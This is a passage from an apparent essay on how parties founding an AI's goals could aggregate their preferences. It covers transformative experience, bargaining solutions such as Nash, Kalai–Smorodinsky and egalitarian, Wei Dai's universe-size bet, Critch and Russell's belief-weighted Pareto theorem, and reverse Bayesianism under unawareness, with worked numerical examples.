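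Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because a person can learn what it is like only by having it. It may also be personally transformative, meaning it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her most basic preferences. Sharing another person's thoughts might well be transformative in both ways.

The argument applies only to preferences that depend on what enhancement feels like. T may oppose enhancement because it would end family life as people know it, and T can say so now. Paul allows that such reasons could settle a choice if they far outweighed the value of the experience. The argument is a bigger problem for W, the party that wants as much wellbeing as possible, because W needs to know how good the new experiences would be.

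Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that a person can judge how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Most people don't know what extreme torture feels like, but they can still rationally refuse to undergo it for a few dollars. In another example, Mary hears of a fairground closet that gives people a very rare experience. Thousands have tried it and all of them valued it greatly, so she has excellent reason to go in. According to Dougherty and colleagues, Paul accepts this about the closet but points out that people often disagree widely about how good a transformative experience is.

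Besides testimony, a person can use others' behaviour or her own similar experiences to predict whether she will like something new. Anyone can see that a dog racing around on a beach is enjoying itself, and someone who hates salty food can predict that she won't like Vegemite. Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out almost all rational decisions, because almost any decision has some chance of leading to a new experience, yet people plainly do make rational decisions.

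This reply is convincing about parenthood, because there are billions of parents to ask. The founding parties can't ask or observe anyone who has an enhancement that doesn't exist yet. They can only look for similar experiences, and shared thoughts resemble both friendship and surveillance. Dougherty and colleagues accept that evidence can be too thin or too mixed to guide a choice, but they see this as a familiar problem that isn't specific to transformative experience. Even so, the parties have no good estimate on the day they have to sign.

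T and W could postpone the decision until some volunteers had tried the enhancement. But if it changes what people want, the volunteers' praise may show only that enhanced people like being enhanced. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational choice should depend only on the preferences a person has beforehand. If T thinks it should and W thinks it shouldn't, hearing the same testimony will not bring them to agree.

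A party might instead rely on its higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what preferences to have. T's members might want never to become people who don't care about their families. Others might want to find out what a new kind of life is like, however it turns out. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a Mary who can expect to value seeing red because she loves novelty and longs to understand what other people feel. Parties can state such preferences before anyone has been enhanced, and T could write its preference about families into the agreement. That clause would rule out some enhancements, but the AI couldn't use it to judge how good or bad the rest are.

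*Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2022) offers a way to put a number on the value of outcomes a person hasn't thought of. Steele and Stefánsson think that a person facing a transformative choice doesn't know all the possible outcomes. She can still group the ones she has missed into a single catch-all outcome and ask how someone exactly like herself, but aware of more possibilities, would value it. If she isn't sure, she takes an average of the possible answers, weighted by how likely each seems.

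Suppose T thinks there is a 70% chance that a better-informed T would rate an enhancement at −50 and a 30% chance that the rating would be +40. T's estimate is then −35 plus 12, or −23. If W rates the enhancement at +30 and the two parties have equal weights, the AI goes ahead. If T had put the chances at 80% and 20%, its estimate would have been −32, and the AI would have held back.

T has almost no evidence for choosing 70% over 80%. The method also tells a person to defer to a future self only if she has become more aware without any change that worsens her judgement. Steele and Stefánsson say that the method may rarely apply. T could use it to defer to someone who had studied enhanced people closely. Whether T should defer to an enhanced person depends on whether the enhancement improves or distorts judgement, and T and W would probably disagree about that.

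## How new options change what each party gets

Suppose T and W agree on exactly what their terms mean, and each can put an exact number on the value of any option. Their agreement can still come to favor one of them. The AI needs a rule for weighing one party's utility against the other's, and a rule that treats both well given the options they know about may treat one of them badly once the AI finds new ones.

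Each outcome can be written as a pair of utilities, with W's first and T's second. If they fail to agree, each gets 0, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). When they sign, the AI has three options. It can pursue wellbeing with no regard for T, which gives (1, 0). It can keep human life just as T wants it, which gives (0, 1). Or it can follow a compromise, which gives (0.7, 0.7). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the same three pairs to study a person who can't decide between two moral theories, treating the theories as parties to a bargain.

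The AI can also choose by lottery. Each party values a lottery at its probability-weighted average, so a fair coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is worth 0.5 to each.

### Five rules that agree at signing

In the table below, u is a party's utility from an outcome and d is its utility at the disagreement point. L and H are the lowest and highest utilities that any available option gives it. (For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, H leaves out any outcome that either party likes less than having no bargain.)

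| Rule | What the AI chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed-weight sum | The outcome with the highest total of weight × u |
| Range-normalised sum | The outcome with the highest total of (u − L) ÷ (H − L) |
| Nash bargaining solution | The outcome with the highest product of the two parties' gains, where each gain is u − d |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | The best outcome at which (u − d) ÷ (H − d) is the same for both parties |
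| Egalitarian solution | The best outcome at which u − d is the same for both parties |

The range-normalised sum puts every party on a scale from 0 to 1, so nobody gets more by using bigger numbers. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the parties' gains. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from different axioms, or requirements a rule should meet, and derives a rule that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. The egalitarian solution, from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), gives each party the same gain.

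With equal weights, all five rules lead to the compromise. Its weighted sum is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for either extreme. Normalising changes nothing because both parties' utilities already run from 0 to 1. The product of the gains from the compromise is 0.49, compared with 0.25 for the coin toss and 0 for either extreme. The compromise also gives both parties the same gain and the same fraction of their best outcome.

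So T and W have little reason to argue about which rule to adopt, or even about the exact weights. A fixed-weight sum selects the compromise whenever W's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same range for a weighted version of the Nash solution, which raises each party's gain to the power of its weight and then multiplies the results.

### An option worth ten times as much to W

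Then the AI learns to make digital minds, which gives it the option of filling the world with happy ones, (10, 0). W values that world at ten times its previous best, while T values it at 0, no better than having no agreement.

If the AI picks (10, 0) with probability p and (0, 1) otherwise, W gets 10p and T gets 1 − p. These lotteries form the line t = 1 − w/10, where w is W's utility and t is T's. One of them gives W 0.7 and T 0.93, so the old compromise is no longer Pareto-optimal. All the Pareto-optimal outcomes are now on the line, and the five rules lead to different parts of it.

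With equal weights, the fixed-weight sum on the line is 0.5 + 0.45w. This is largest at w = 10, so the AI chooses (10, 0) and T gets nothing. T would have needed more than 10/11 of the total weight to prevent this.

Under the range-normalised sum, W's utilities now run from 0 to 10, so the AI divides them by ten. The total is w/10 + t, which equals 1 everywhere on the line. Giving W everything therefore ties with giving T everything and with every lottery between them, so the rule doesn't select any of them. If the new option were worth even 0.01 to T instead of 0, the AI would choose it outright.

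The Nash product on the line is w × (1 − w/10), or w − w²/10. It is largest where its slope, 1 − w/5, is zero, which is at w = 5 and gives (5, 0.5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires w/10 to equal t. Since t is also 1 − w/10, both must be one half, which again gives (5, 0.5). W's utility rises from 0.7 to 5, while T's falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

Only the egalitarian solution is sure to leave both parties better off. It requires w to equal t, so w = 1 − w/10. Solving this gives w = 10/11, so each party gets about 0.91.

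The weights that hardly mattered at signing now matter a great deal. Under the weighted Nash solution, T's utility on the new line equals its weight. If T had casually accepted a weight of 0.3, its utility would now be 0.3, and it would need a weight of 0.7 to keep the 0.7 it had before.

A much smaller discovery could also hurt T. The next table gives T's utility under each rule, with equal weights, for new options of different sizes.

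| New option | Fixed-weight sum | Range-normalised sum | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.2, 0) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| (10, 0) | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| (1000, 0) | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, T starts to lose as soon as W's best option improves. Under the Nash solution and the fixed-weight sum, T starts to lose once the new option is worth more than 1.4 to W. However much the new option is worth to W, T always gets at least 0.5 under Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, whereas the fixed-weight sum leaves T with nothing.

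The outcome (5, 0.5) is a coin toss for the whole future, and T may not think of it as half a victory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a similar worry about a donor who can't decide between fighting poverty and helping animals. The Nash solution can support splitting the money, but tossing a coin for the whole sum scores just as well under it, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be equally happy with the coin. Peitler argues that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is rational, because nobody should do strictly better or worse by randomising. Together with other standard axioms, this requirement singles out the range-normalised sum, which leads to the tie in T and W's case.

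T and W could forbid lotteries. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would then all keep the old compromise, because (10, 0) gives T no gain. But T and W would be giving up lotteries they both prefer to the compromise, and the AI might still be able to mix the two futures by dividing resources between them.

### Why T can lose when the options improve

Extra options can leave a party worse off, even though the AI is free to ignore them. Economists call a rule strongly monotonic if adding options never makes any party worse off, provided the disagreement point stays the same. Kıbrıs (2008) surveys bargaining rules in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* and reports that the egalitarian solution is strongly monotonic, while the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the plain sum of utilities are not.

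The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution offers a weaker guarantee. In a two-party bargain, new options can't hurt one party if they leave the other party's best outcome unchanged. The guarantee covers W, because T's best outcome is still 1, but not T, because W's best outcome has risen from 1 to 10.

A new option can leave a party worse off under the Nash solution even when neither party's best outcome has changed. Suppose the AI had discovered (1, 0.6) instead of (10, 0). The Nash solution would select this outcome because its product of gains, 0.6, is the highest available. T would drop from 0.7 to 0.6, while W would rise to 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given each party about 0.71.

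Nash's rule has a different advantage, which is that the AI keeps its choice if other options turn out to be impossible. The parties then don't have to reopen their bargain whenever a technology they never meant to use proves unworkable. Nash made this property an axiom, but *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) notes that it has long been criticized, and develops rules that lie between Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

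A rule in between the two solutions would not give T more in the case with (10, 0), because three of the axioms behind both solutions already determine the outcome. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal. If the problem looks the same from both sides, the parties must get the same. And multiplying all of one party's utilities by a positive number must not change what the AI does, because the party's preferences are still the same. Dividing W's utilities by ten makes the line of possible outcomes run from (1, 0) to (0, 1). This line looks the same from both sides, so each party must get 0.5. Multiplying W's utilities by ten again gives (5, 0.5).

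*Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* calls bargains of this shape triangular and describes them as the simplest kind. In this bargain, any rule that meets all three axioms lowers T from 0.7 to 0.5, so the parties have to give up an axiom to protect T.

### What equal gains cost

The egalitarian solution does not satisfy the axiom about multiplying utilities. The AI can't use it to determine when T and W have gained equally unless they first agree how much of W's utility counts as much as one unit of T's. At an exchange rate of one to one, each gets 0.91. If ten units of W's utility counted as one of T's, the result would be (5, 0.5), the same as under Nash.

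Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate the tariff the country will charge on European imports. The EU's utility is 1 − t and the country's is t, where t is the tariff rate, and both get 0 if the talks fail. All the rules that compare gains set the tariff at one half. Doubling the EU's utility numbers doesn't change what it prefers, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still give one half. But the egalitarian solution gives two thirds, because the EU now appears to gain twice as much from the same deal.

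*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two views of utility in bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are based on the view that utilities are numbers with no meaning beyond one party's preferences, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions are based on the view that utilities are something concrete that can be compared, such as willingness to pay. T and W may well doubt that any true exchange rate exists between the survival of ordinary family life and the happiness of digital minds.

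They could still choose a rate by convention, such as counting each party's best option at signing as 1 and keeping that rate forever. The AI would then have a definite instruction, but W might regret it. After the discovery of (10, 0), T would get 91% of its best outcome and W only 9% of its own. If the new option were worth 1,000 to W, the egalitarian solution would give each party 0.999, while a coin toss would have been worth 500 to W. T can reply that W is still better off than it was under the old compromise. The result is fair if fairness means equal gains, but not if it means equal fractions of what each party could have had. T and W could easily have left that question open at signing, when both definitions led to 0.7.

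The difficulty remains with more parties. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) consider groups in which some members can cooperate without the rest. They show that, given some other weak axioms, the only monotonic solutions are still egalitarian ones, which compare utilities between people.

The guarantee also fails if the new technology changes what a party could get on its own. Suppose W could use digital minds to secure a utility of 3 without T's cooperation. The disagreement point would become (3, 0), and giving both parties equal gains from there would result in about (3.64, 0.64), leaving T with less than its original 0.7. Under the Nash solution, T would get even less, 0.35. To be sure of never losing, T would need W to agree at signing that later discoveries won't move the disagreement point.

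### Bargaining upwards from the old deal

T and W could instead agree to move the disagreement point to the current outcome whenever the AI finds new options, and bargain only over improvements on it. With (0.7, 0.7) as the disagreement point, the AI maximises (w − 0.7) × (t − 0.7) on the new line, which gives about (1.85, 0.82). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same result. Both parties gain, without anyone having to compare T's utility with W's.

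But the result now depends on the order of discovery. If the parties had known about (10, 0) when they signed, either rule would have given W a utility of 5. W gets 1.85 only because the discovery came later. Each party would therefore have a reason to hurry some lines of research and delay others, to secure a good starting point before the other side's options improve.

The egalitarian solution avoids this. If the parties start from (0.7, 0.7) and each gain about 0.21 more, they reach (0.91, 0.91), the same result as bargaining over everything at once. Kalai used this match between bargaining in steps and bargaining all at once to characterise the family of rules that includes the egalitarian solution. But the parties still have to set an exchange rate between their utilities.

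### Options that nobody would choose

An option can change the outcome even if every party thinks it is terrible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker named Abdullah who is unsure whether all sentient animals matter morally or only humans do. Each of his four applications has two scores, the first on the all-species view and the second on the humans-only view. Giving cash to poor communities scores (10, 10), leaflets promoting veganism score (20, 0), and wiping out a disease that affects people and some animals scores (15, 9). Injecting rats with random chemicals to look for migraine treatments scores (−50, 0).

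Abdullah has no reason to fund the rat experiments, since cash is better on both views. He should presumably choose among the other three projects as if nobody had sent that one in. But suppose he gives the two views equal weight and uses a range-normalised sum. Without the rat experiments, the disease project wins with 1.4, against 1 each for cash and leaflets. With them, the range of scores on the all-species view grows from 10 points to 70, so differences among the other three count for much less on that view. Cash now scores 1.86 and the disease project 1.83, so Abdullah funds cash instead.

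The same thing could happen to T and W. An AI that can make happy digital minds can probably make miserable ones too, which might give it the option (−10, 0). W's utilities would then run from −10 to 10. On the range-normalised scale, W's favourite outcome would score 1 in total and T's would score 1.5, so the AI would choose (0, 1). The new option, which W hates and T doesn't want, would turn the tie into a complete defeat for W.

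Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the range only over Pareto-optimal options, which would exclude the rat experiments and the miserable minds. The Nash solution needs a similar precaution, because a very bad new option can move the disagreement point if the parties define it as the worst available result for each of them. But neither precaution helps T with (10, 0), since that option is Pareto-optimal.

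### Choices settled separately or together

The Nash solution has another problem when an agreement covers many choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has to make two unrelated decisions. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. She is evenly divided between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. In the table, the utilitarian score comes first.

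| | Kill one | Let two die |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give to reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Give to local homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing one person, but gives far more weight to where the money goes. Common-sense morality slightly favours giving to the homeless, but gives far more weight to not killing. If Jenny treats both decisions as a single bargain between the theories, with the worst Pareto-optimal score for each theory as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to let the two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk. Each theory gets its preferred outcome on the decision that it gives more weight to, and scores 9 out of a possible 10.

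If Jenny takes the decisions one at a time, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each. With only two options and equal weights, it makes no difference that the stakes are nineteen times as high under one theory as under the other. The four combinations are then equally likely, and each theory's average score is 0. There is a one in four chance that Jenny kills someone and gives to the homeless, which scores −9 under both theories.

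Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the separate decisions small worlds and the combined decision a grander world. Ideally a person would bargain over every choice she will ever face as one problem, but nobody can do that, and there seems to be no principled way to divide the problem into smaller ones. They count this against the Nash approach. A fixed-weight sum gives the same answer whether the decisions are made separately or together, as long as they are independent. A range-normalised sum does so only if the ranges stay fixed, because recalculating them for each of Jenny's decisions would produce a tie both times.

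For a goal agreement, the obstacle is ignorance as well as complexity. Suppose the AI learns to redesign human bodies, and decades later learns to fill distant galaxies with digital minds. T cares mostly about the bodies and W mostly about the galaxies, so a deal covering both could satisfy each almost completely. But when they have to decide about bodies, neither has thought of filling galaxies. W can't give up its plans for human bodies in return for the galaxies, because it doesn't yet know it will want the galaxies. So the AI tosses a coin to decide about bodies and later another to decide about galaxies, and T and W may each lose what they cared about most.

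Whoever wins the first toss could promise a concession on a later choice, but the parties would have to decide how big it should be when neither of them can describe that choice.

### Bargaining while poor and while rich

The date of a bargain can change its result even if nobody's preferences change. Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point about people whose utility has two parts. One part comes from goods such as food and comfort, which matter less as a person gets more of them. The other rises steadily with resources, without limit. While such people are poor, a Nash bargain can give them most of what they want by providing basic goods. Once they are very rich, only the unlimited part still matters to them, and they are much harder to satisfy.

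T might be easily satisfied but still have a mild wish for more, such as owning galaxies as collector's items. Suppose T's first unit of resources adds 100 to its utility and each further unit adds 1, while each unit W gets adds 1 to W's utility. They use the Nash solution to divide 10 units, and neither gets any without a bargain. If T gets 1 unit, the product of their gains is 100 × 9, or 900. If T gets 2, the product falls to 101 × 8, or 808, and it keeps falling as T gets more. So T gets 1 unit and W gets 9.

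Now suppose T and W wait until economic growth has given T its first unit, and then divide another 10 units. Each unit is worth 1 to either party, so the Nash solution gives them 5 each. T gets as much for its faint wish for galaxies as W gets for everything it cares about, because the Nash solution doesn't depend on how strong one party's wishes are compared with the other's.

W should therefore want to bargain early, and a far-sighted T should want to wait. The timing could make a very large difference if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, advanced AI makes the people in charge millions or even billions of times richer than their counterparts today. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see a reason for everyone to agree early, at least on a procedure. People don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, so they may accept a fair procedure today that some would reject once they knew.

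## Bargains struck on forecasts that proved wrong

In 2014 the computer engineer Wei Dai described a bet between two people who don't know how much computation the universe will allow. Tom is a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of wellbeing and cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares only about her own life, and mostly about the near future. Both think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support at least 3^^^3 computing operations, and a 50% chance that it can support only 10^120. The smaller number is a 1 followed by 120 zeros. The larger is a tower of powers of three more than seven trillion levels high, and next to it the smaller one is negligible. (Dai made up the figures for convenience.)

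They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, which is $1 million. If it turns out to be large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. On average, Tom loses $450,000 from this deal. But he wants money to improve the odds that civilisation survives and fills the universe with good lives. If a dollar improves those odds equally in either universe, it does far more good in the large one, which has room for more lives. Tom gains from the deal as long as a dollar is worth more than ten times as much to him in the large universe as in the small one, and the actual ratio is far higher. Eve can enjoy her money for only one lifetime, so she values a dollar about equally in both.

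Dai's best guess, based on the cosmology of the time, was that the universe can support computation for only a finite time, with a total of about 10^120 operations. So Tom must hand over his $1 million. That leaves him nothing to spend on a universe that is small only in comparison with 3^^^3 and could still hold far more lives than have been lived so far.

W, the party that wants as much wellbeing as possible, might make the same kind of deal with T, which wants human life to stay recognisable. W would accept a low weight if the AI can reach only a few galaxies, in return for a high weight if it can reach billions.

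### Trades between moral theories

Dai was mainly interested in people who aren't sure which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that such a person imagine a moral parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true, the delegates negotiate, and she does what they decide. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) defends a similar view, in which each theory's representative controls a share of the person's resources. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and a 60% chance that it is fine. The first view's representative cares a great deal about what she eats and the second's hardly minds, so they might agree that she will order the salad now and do more charity work later.

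If delegates can trade, they can also make Tom and Eve's bet. Before learning the size of the universe, delegates who cared about its unused resources would have traded their votes in a small universe for more votes in a large one. Dai concluded that delegates who care little about those resources should now control his own parliament.

Unlike Tom and Eve, the delegates Dai imagines never actually made a deal. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai restates the argument as a claim that it may be rational for someone who should have made such a deal to behave as if she had. Dai allows that a total utilitarian may not accept this. Founding parties can't dismiss their agreement as easily, because they will actually have signed it.

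A person could avoid the problem by ruling out trades between her moral theories, but she would then sometimes choose an option even though every theory she takes seriously ranks the same alternative higher. Dai became more sceptical of the moral parliament because of the puzzle, but noticed that it is a problem for other methods too. Looking for Pareto-optimal choices means accepting trades that all sides want, including those that depend on a forecast.

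Commenters on the puzzle suggested several solutions. One was for the parliament to avoid unconditional transfers of resources and make deals that depend on what people later discover. But Tom and Eve's deal is already conditional, since Tom gives up his money only if the universe turns out to be small. He accepts that condition because he cares much more about what happens if it isn't.

Another commenter thought the problem was how much the parliament decides at one time. If it settles only the next choice, it misses useful trades between present and future choices. If it settles every future choice at once, it needs a plan for each way the person's moral views might change. The commenter thought the second approach was probably better, though messy.

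A third reply was that one side may be unable to keep its promise. If the universe is large, the self-interested part of a person has to accept big sacrifices, and these might make her too miserable to do useful work. The utilitarian part would then have no reason to give anything up in return for the promise. This may be true of people, but founding parties might have an AI that can enforce the deal.

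The same commenter doubted that anyone needs an imaginary deal to explain a change of plan. A philanthropist who splits her money equally between near-term and long-term causes might reasonably move some to near-term causes when she learns that the future is smaller than she hoped. That explains a modest shift, but not why Tom should give away everything.

### Rewriting the deal with today's evidence

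One worry about following old deals is that they leave a person under the "dead hand" of her past evidence. She may have agreed to let an unlikely theory take charge if some event occurred, because the event seemed improbable, and later discover that it seemed so only because her evidence was poor. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed that she instead follow the contract her theories would have made in the past given the evidence she has now.

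This frees Tom from his debt. If he and Eve had known that the universe was small, Eve would have had nothing to offer, since her $100,000 was payable only in a large universe. They would have made no deal, so Tom keeps his $1 million. But the repair would also have cancelled the deal if the universe had been large, because Eve would have known that Tom would never have to pay her and wouldn't have promised him $100,000 for nothing.

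So the repair cancels a fair bet as soon as anyone knows the result. It would cancel insurance too, because no insurer who knew that hail was about to destroy a farmer's crop would sell the farmer a policy. People who expect a rule to cancel their bets have no reason to make them, so they lose whatever they hoped to gain by betting.

Applying the repair only to forecasts based on bad evidence, and letting people bear ordinary bad luck, would still cancel nearly all bets about what an AI will discover. The size of the universe was settled long before Tom and Eve met, and their 50% only expressed how little they knew. The laws of nature likewise already determine which technologies are possible, so most bets about an AI's discoveries are also made on poor evidence.

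The repair makes more sense for one uncertain person than for separate parties. When she ignores an old deal between her theories, she cheats nobody, because she is on both sides of it. But Eve risked losing $100,000, and Tom would be taking away her winnings.

When an unforeseen option appears, rewriting the deal as if the parties had known about it can help or hurt a party. In the example where the AI learns to make digital minds worth ten times W's previous best outcome, equal fixed weights leave T with nothing. Had the parties known about digital minds and used the Nash solution, T would have got 0.5, so rewriting the deal helps T. But if their agreement had preserved the old compromise, T would have 0.7, and rewriting it would reduce this to 0.5. The parties would also have to agree on which bargaining rule they would have used in a negotiation that never took place.

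### Weights that follow the better forecaster

An agreement can include bets about the future even if nobody writes them down as bets. Critch and Russell show this with Alice, Bob and the robot that divides their cake. As before, each of them values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole at 30. Now Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, which is more than the 20 each would get from sharing.

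A robot with fixed weights can't follow this plan, because the colour makes no difference to its weighted sums. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply here, since Alice and Bob have different beliefs.

Critch and Russell prove a more general theorem. When parties have different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal AI must choose the action with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w₁ is the first party's starting weight. P₁ is the probability the party originally assigned to everything the AI has observed so far, given the AI's actions. E₁ is the utility the party would expect from the action after updating its beliefs on those observations. The other three terms are the corresponding quantities for the second party. A party therefore gains influence whenever it predicts the AI's observations better than the other party does.

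If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Alice then gets the whole cake, because giving it all to her scores 0.9 × 30, or 27, while sharing it still scores 20.

T and W could make a larger bet of this kind. Suppose the AI has the three options from the earlier example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the compromise (0.7, 0.7), with W's utility listed first. Before choosing, it will look for microbes on two moons. T thinks the chance of finding them on each moon is 20%, W thinks it is 80%, and both think the results are independent. Microbes would not change what either party wants. The parties start with equal weights.

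| Moons with microbes | Chance according to T | Chance according to W | W's weight afterwards | The AI's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 4% | 64% | 0.94 | (1, 0) |
| One | 32% | 32% | 0.50 | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Neither | 64% | 4% | 0.06 | (0, 1) |

T and W each expect 0.64 × 1 plus 0.32 × 0.7, or about 0.86, so both prefer this to a guaranteed 0.7. But if both moons have microbes, T was wrong about them and so loses everything it cares about.

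Being right about microbes doesn't make W's values any better. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, admits that the result is a little counterintuitive but points out that Pareto optimality requires it. A policy isn't Pareto-optimal if the parties could still add a bet that both of them want.

But Pareto optimality is arguably a poor standard when people disagree about facts. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from their bet, but they can't both be right. Whatever the true chance that the cake is red, at least one of them has no better than an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth at most 15 to that person, compared with 20 from sharing. They both like the bet only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. A mediator who cared about both might advise them to share the cake.

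The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Critch calls this unrealistic when one party has seen evidence that the other hasn't. Alice might want to give up some of her weight in return for Bob's information. She might also exaggerate how well she could do without Bob so that he offers her a higher weight, so a working agreement would have to give the parties a reason to be honest.

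Even honest parties may regret their bets. Critch and Russell think contracts with explicit bets could attract more parties, provided everyone stays willing to honour them after someone loses. If an AI enforces the terms, the loser's willingness may not matter, which makes the promise more credible but also makes it more dangerous to promise too much.

### Events to which nobody gave a probability

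T and W can include microbes in their bet because both have thought of them. The theorem requires a fixed list of everything the AI might observe and do, and an unforeseen option isn't on that list. If the AI treats such an option as an event with zero probability, the results are absurd.

Suppose W had given digital minds a one-in-a-million chance and T had never thought of them. As soon as the AI discovers how to make them, T's weight is multiplied by zero, and no later success at forecasting can restore it. The AI would treat T's failure to think of digital minds as if T had been certain they would never be made. If W had not thought of them either, both weights would become zero and every action would score zero, so the theorem would allow the AI to do anything.

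The parties need some way to revise their beliefs when they become aware of new possibilities. The best-known proposal comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Suppose T wonders which technology will change daily life most, and gives medicine 60%, food production 30% and towns on Mars 10%. Then somebody mentions digital minds, and T gives them 20%. Under reverse Bayesianism, T reduces its old probabilities in proportion, to 48%, 24% and 8%, so medicine is still twice as likely as food production.

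*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule as new P(E) ÷ new P(F) = old P(E) ÷ old P(F), for any two events E and F that a person was already aware of. The rule adds a possibility and lowers the probabilities of the others in proportion, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning rules out possibilities and raises the rest in proportion. If T later learned that digital minds were impossible, ordinary updating would return its probabilities to 60%, 30% and 10%.

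Karni and Vierø distinguish new actions and outcomes, which enlarge what a person can think about, from new links between familiar actions and outcomes. T might have known about powerful computers and conscious minds, but assumed that no computer could produce a mind. Discovering that link would lead T to assign some probability to an event T had ruled out.

The rule supports keeping old bets about old possibilities. If T and W bet on medicine against food production at odds of two to one, hearing about digital minds doesn't make those odds unfair. But the rule doesn't determine whether to assign digital minds a probability of 20% or 2%. It helps even less once the AI has made digital minds, because both parties then give their existence a probability of one. Nobody can use the rule to work out what odds T would have accepted at signing.

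The old ratios may change too. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that rule out something a person had thought possible. *Unforeseen Evidence* points out that even someone who follows reverse Bayesianism may end up with beliefs that also reflect ordinary learning. If an AI builds a digital mind in front of T, T learns that such minds are possible and that computers are more powerful than T thought. That could make T more confident about new medicines and less confident that people will ever bother to live on Mars.

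A person can also learn from who tells her about a possibility. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) models people who can reason about their own unawareness and that of others, and for whom a disclosure can provide information as well as a new idea. If W suddenly mentions digital minds during a negotiation, T should wonder why. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses a related objection, that reverse Bayesianism may not suit strategic settings because an opponent may have chosen which possibilities to mention. It keeps the old ratios only for the types of opponent that a person can't rule out after the disclosure.

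### Putting a price on surprises

The parties could try to allow for surprises in advance. Karni and Vierø (2014) model a person who expects to discover things she can't yet imagine. She has a belief about how likely such a discovery is, and she assigns a utility to outcomes that she can't describe and that may not exist.

Suppose T thinks there is a 10% chance of an important surprise, which would leave it with 0.2 on average instead of the 0.7 it gets from the compromise. Its expected value is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. T should be willing to accept any guarantee above 0.65 that holds whatever the AI discovers, and W might instead pay T to accept the risk. If T took the payment and the surprise turned out badly, T could hardly complain that it had never heard of digital minds, because it would have agreed to bear the risk of whatever came up.

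T's figure of 10% may be worth very little, though. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people who care about all the consequences of their actions can't compare strategies this way. There are so few constraints on how to model possibilities nobody has thought of that a single expected value would be falsely precise. If T can only say that the chance of a bad surprise is between 5% and 50%, its expected utility could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.675, and T can't tell whether a guarantee of 0.6 is a good deal.

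The argument is a bigger problem for W than for T, because W cares about wellbeing anywhere in the universe, while T mainly needs to know whether ordinary human life will survive. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) restates the argument and invites criticism. A critic has objected that it is unclear when someone's understanding of a choice becomes too coarse for her to trust her best guess. Founding parties might reasonably trust a rough guess about the next ten years without trusting one about the next million.

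### A lost bet and a risk nobody accepted

Tom has a weak complaint against Eve. He had considered a small universe, gave it a 50% chance, and accepted the risk in return for Eve's promise to pay if the universe was large. T has a much stronger complaint when digital minds upset its agreement with W, because it had never considered them and W had given it nothing for taking the risk. Saying that T must live with the result treats it as the loser of a bet it never made.

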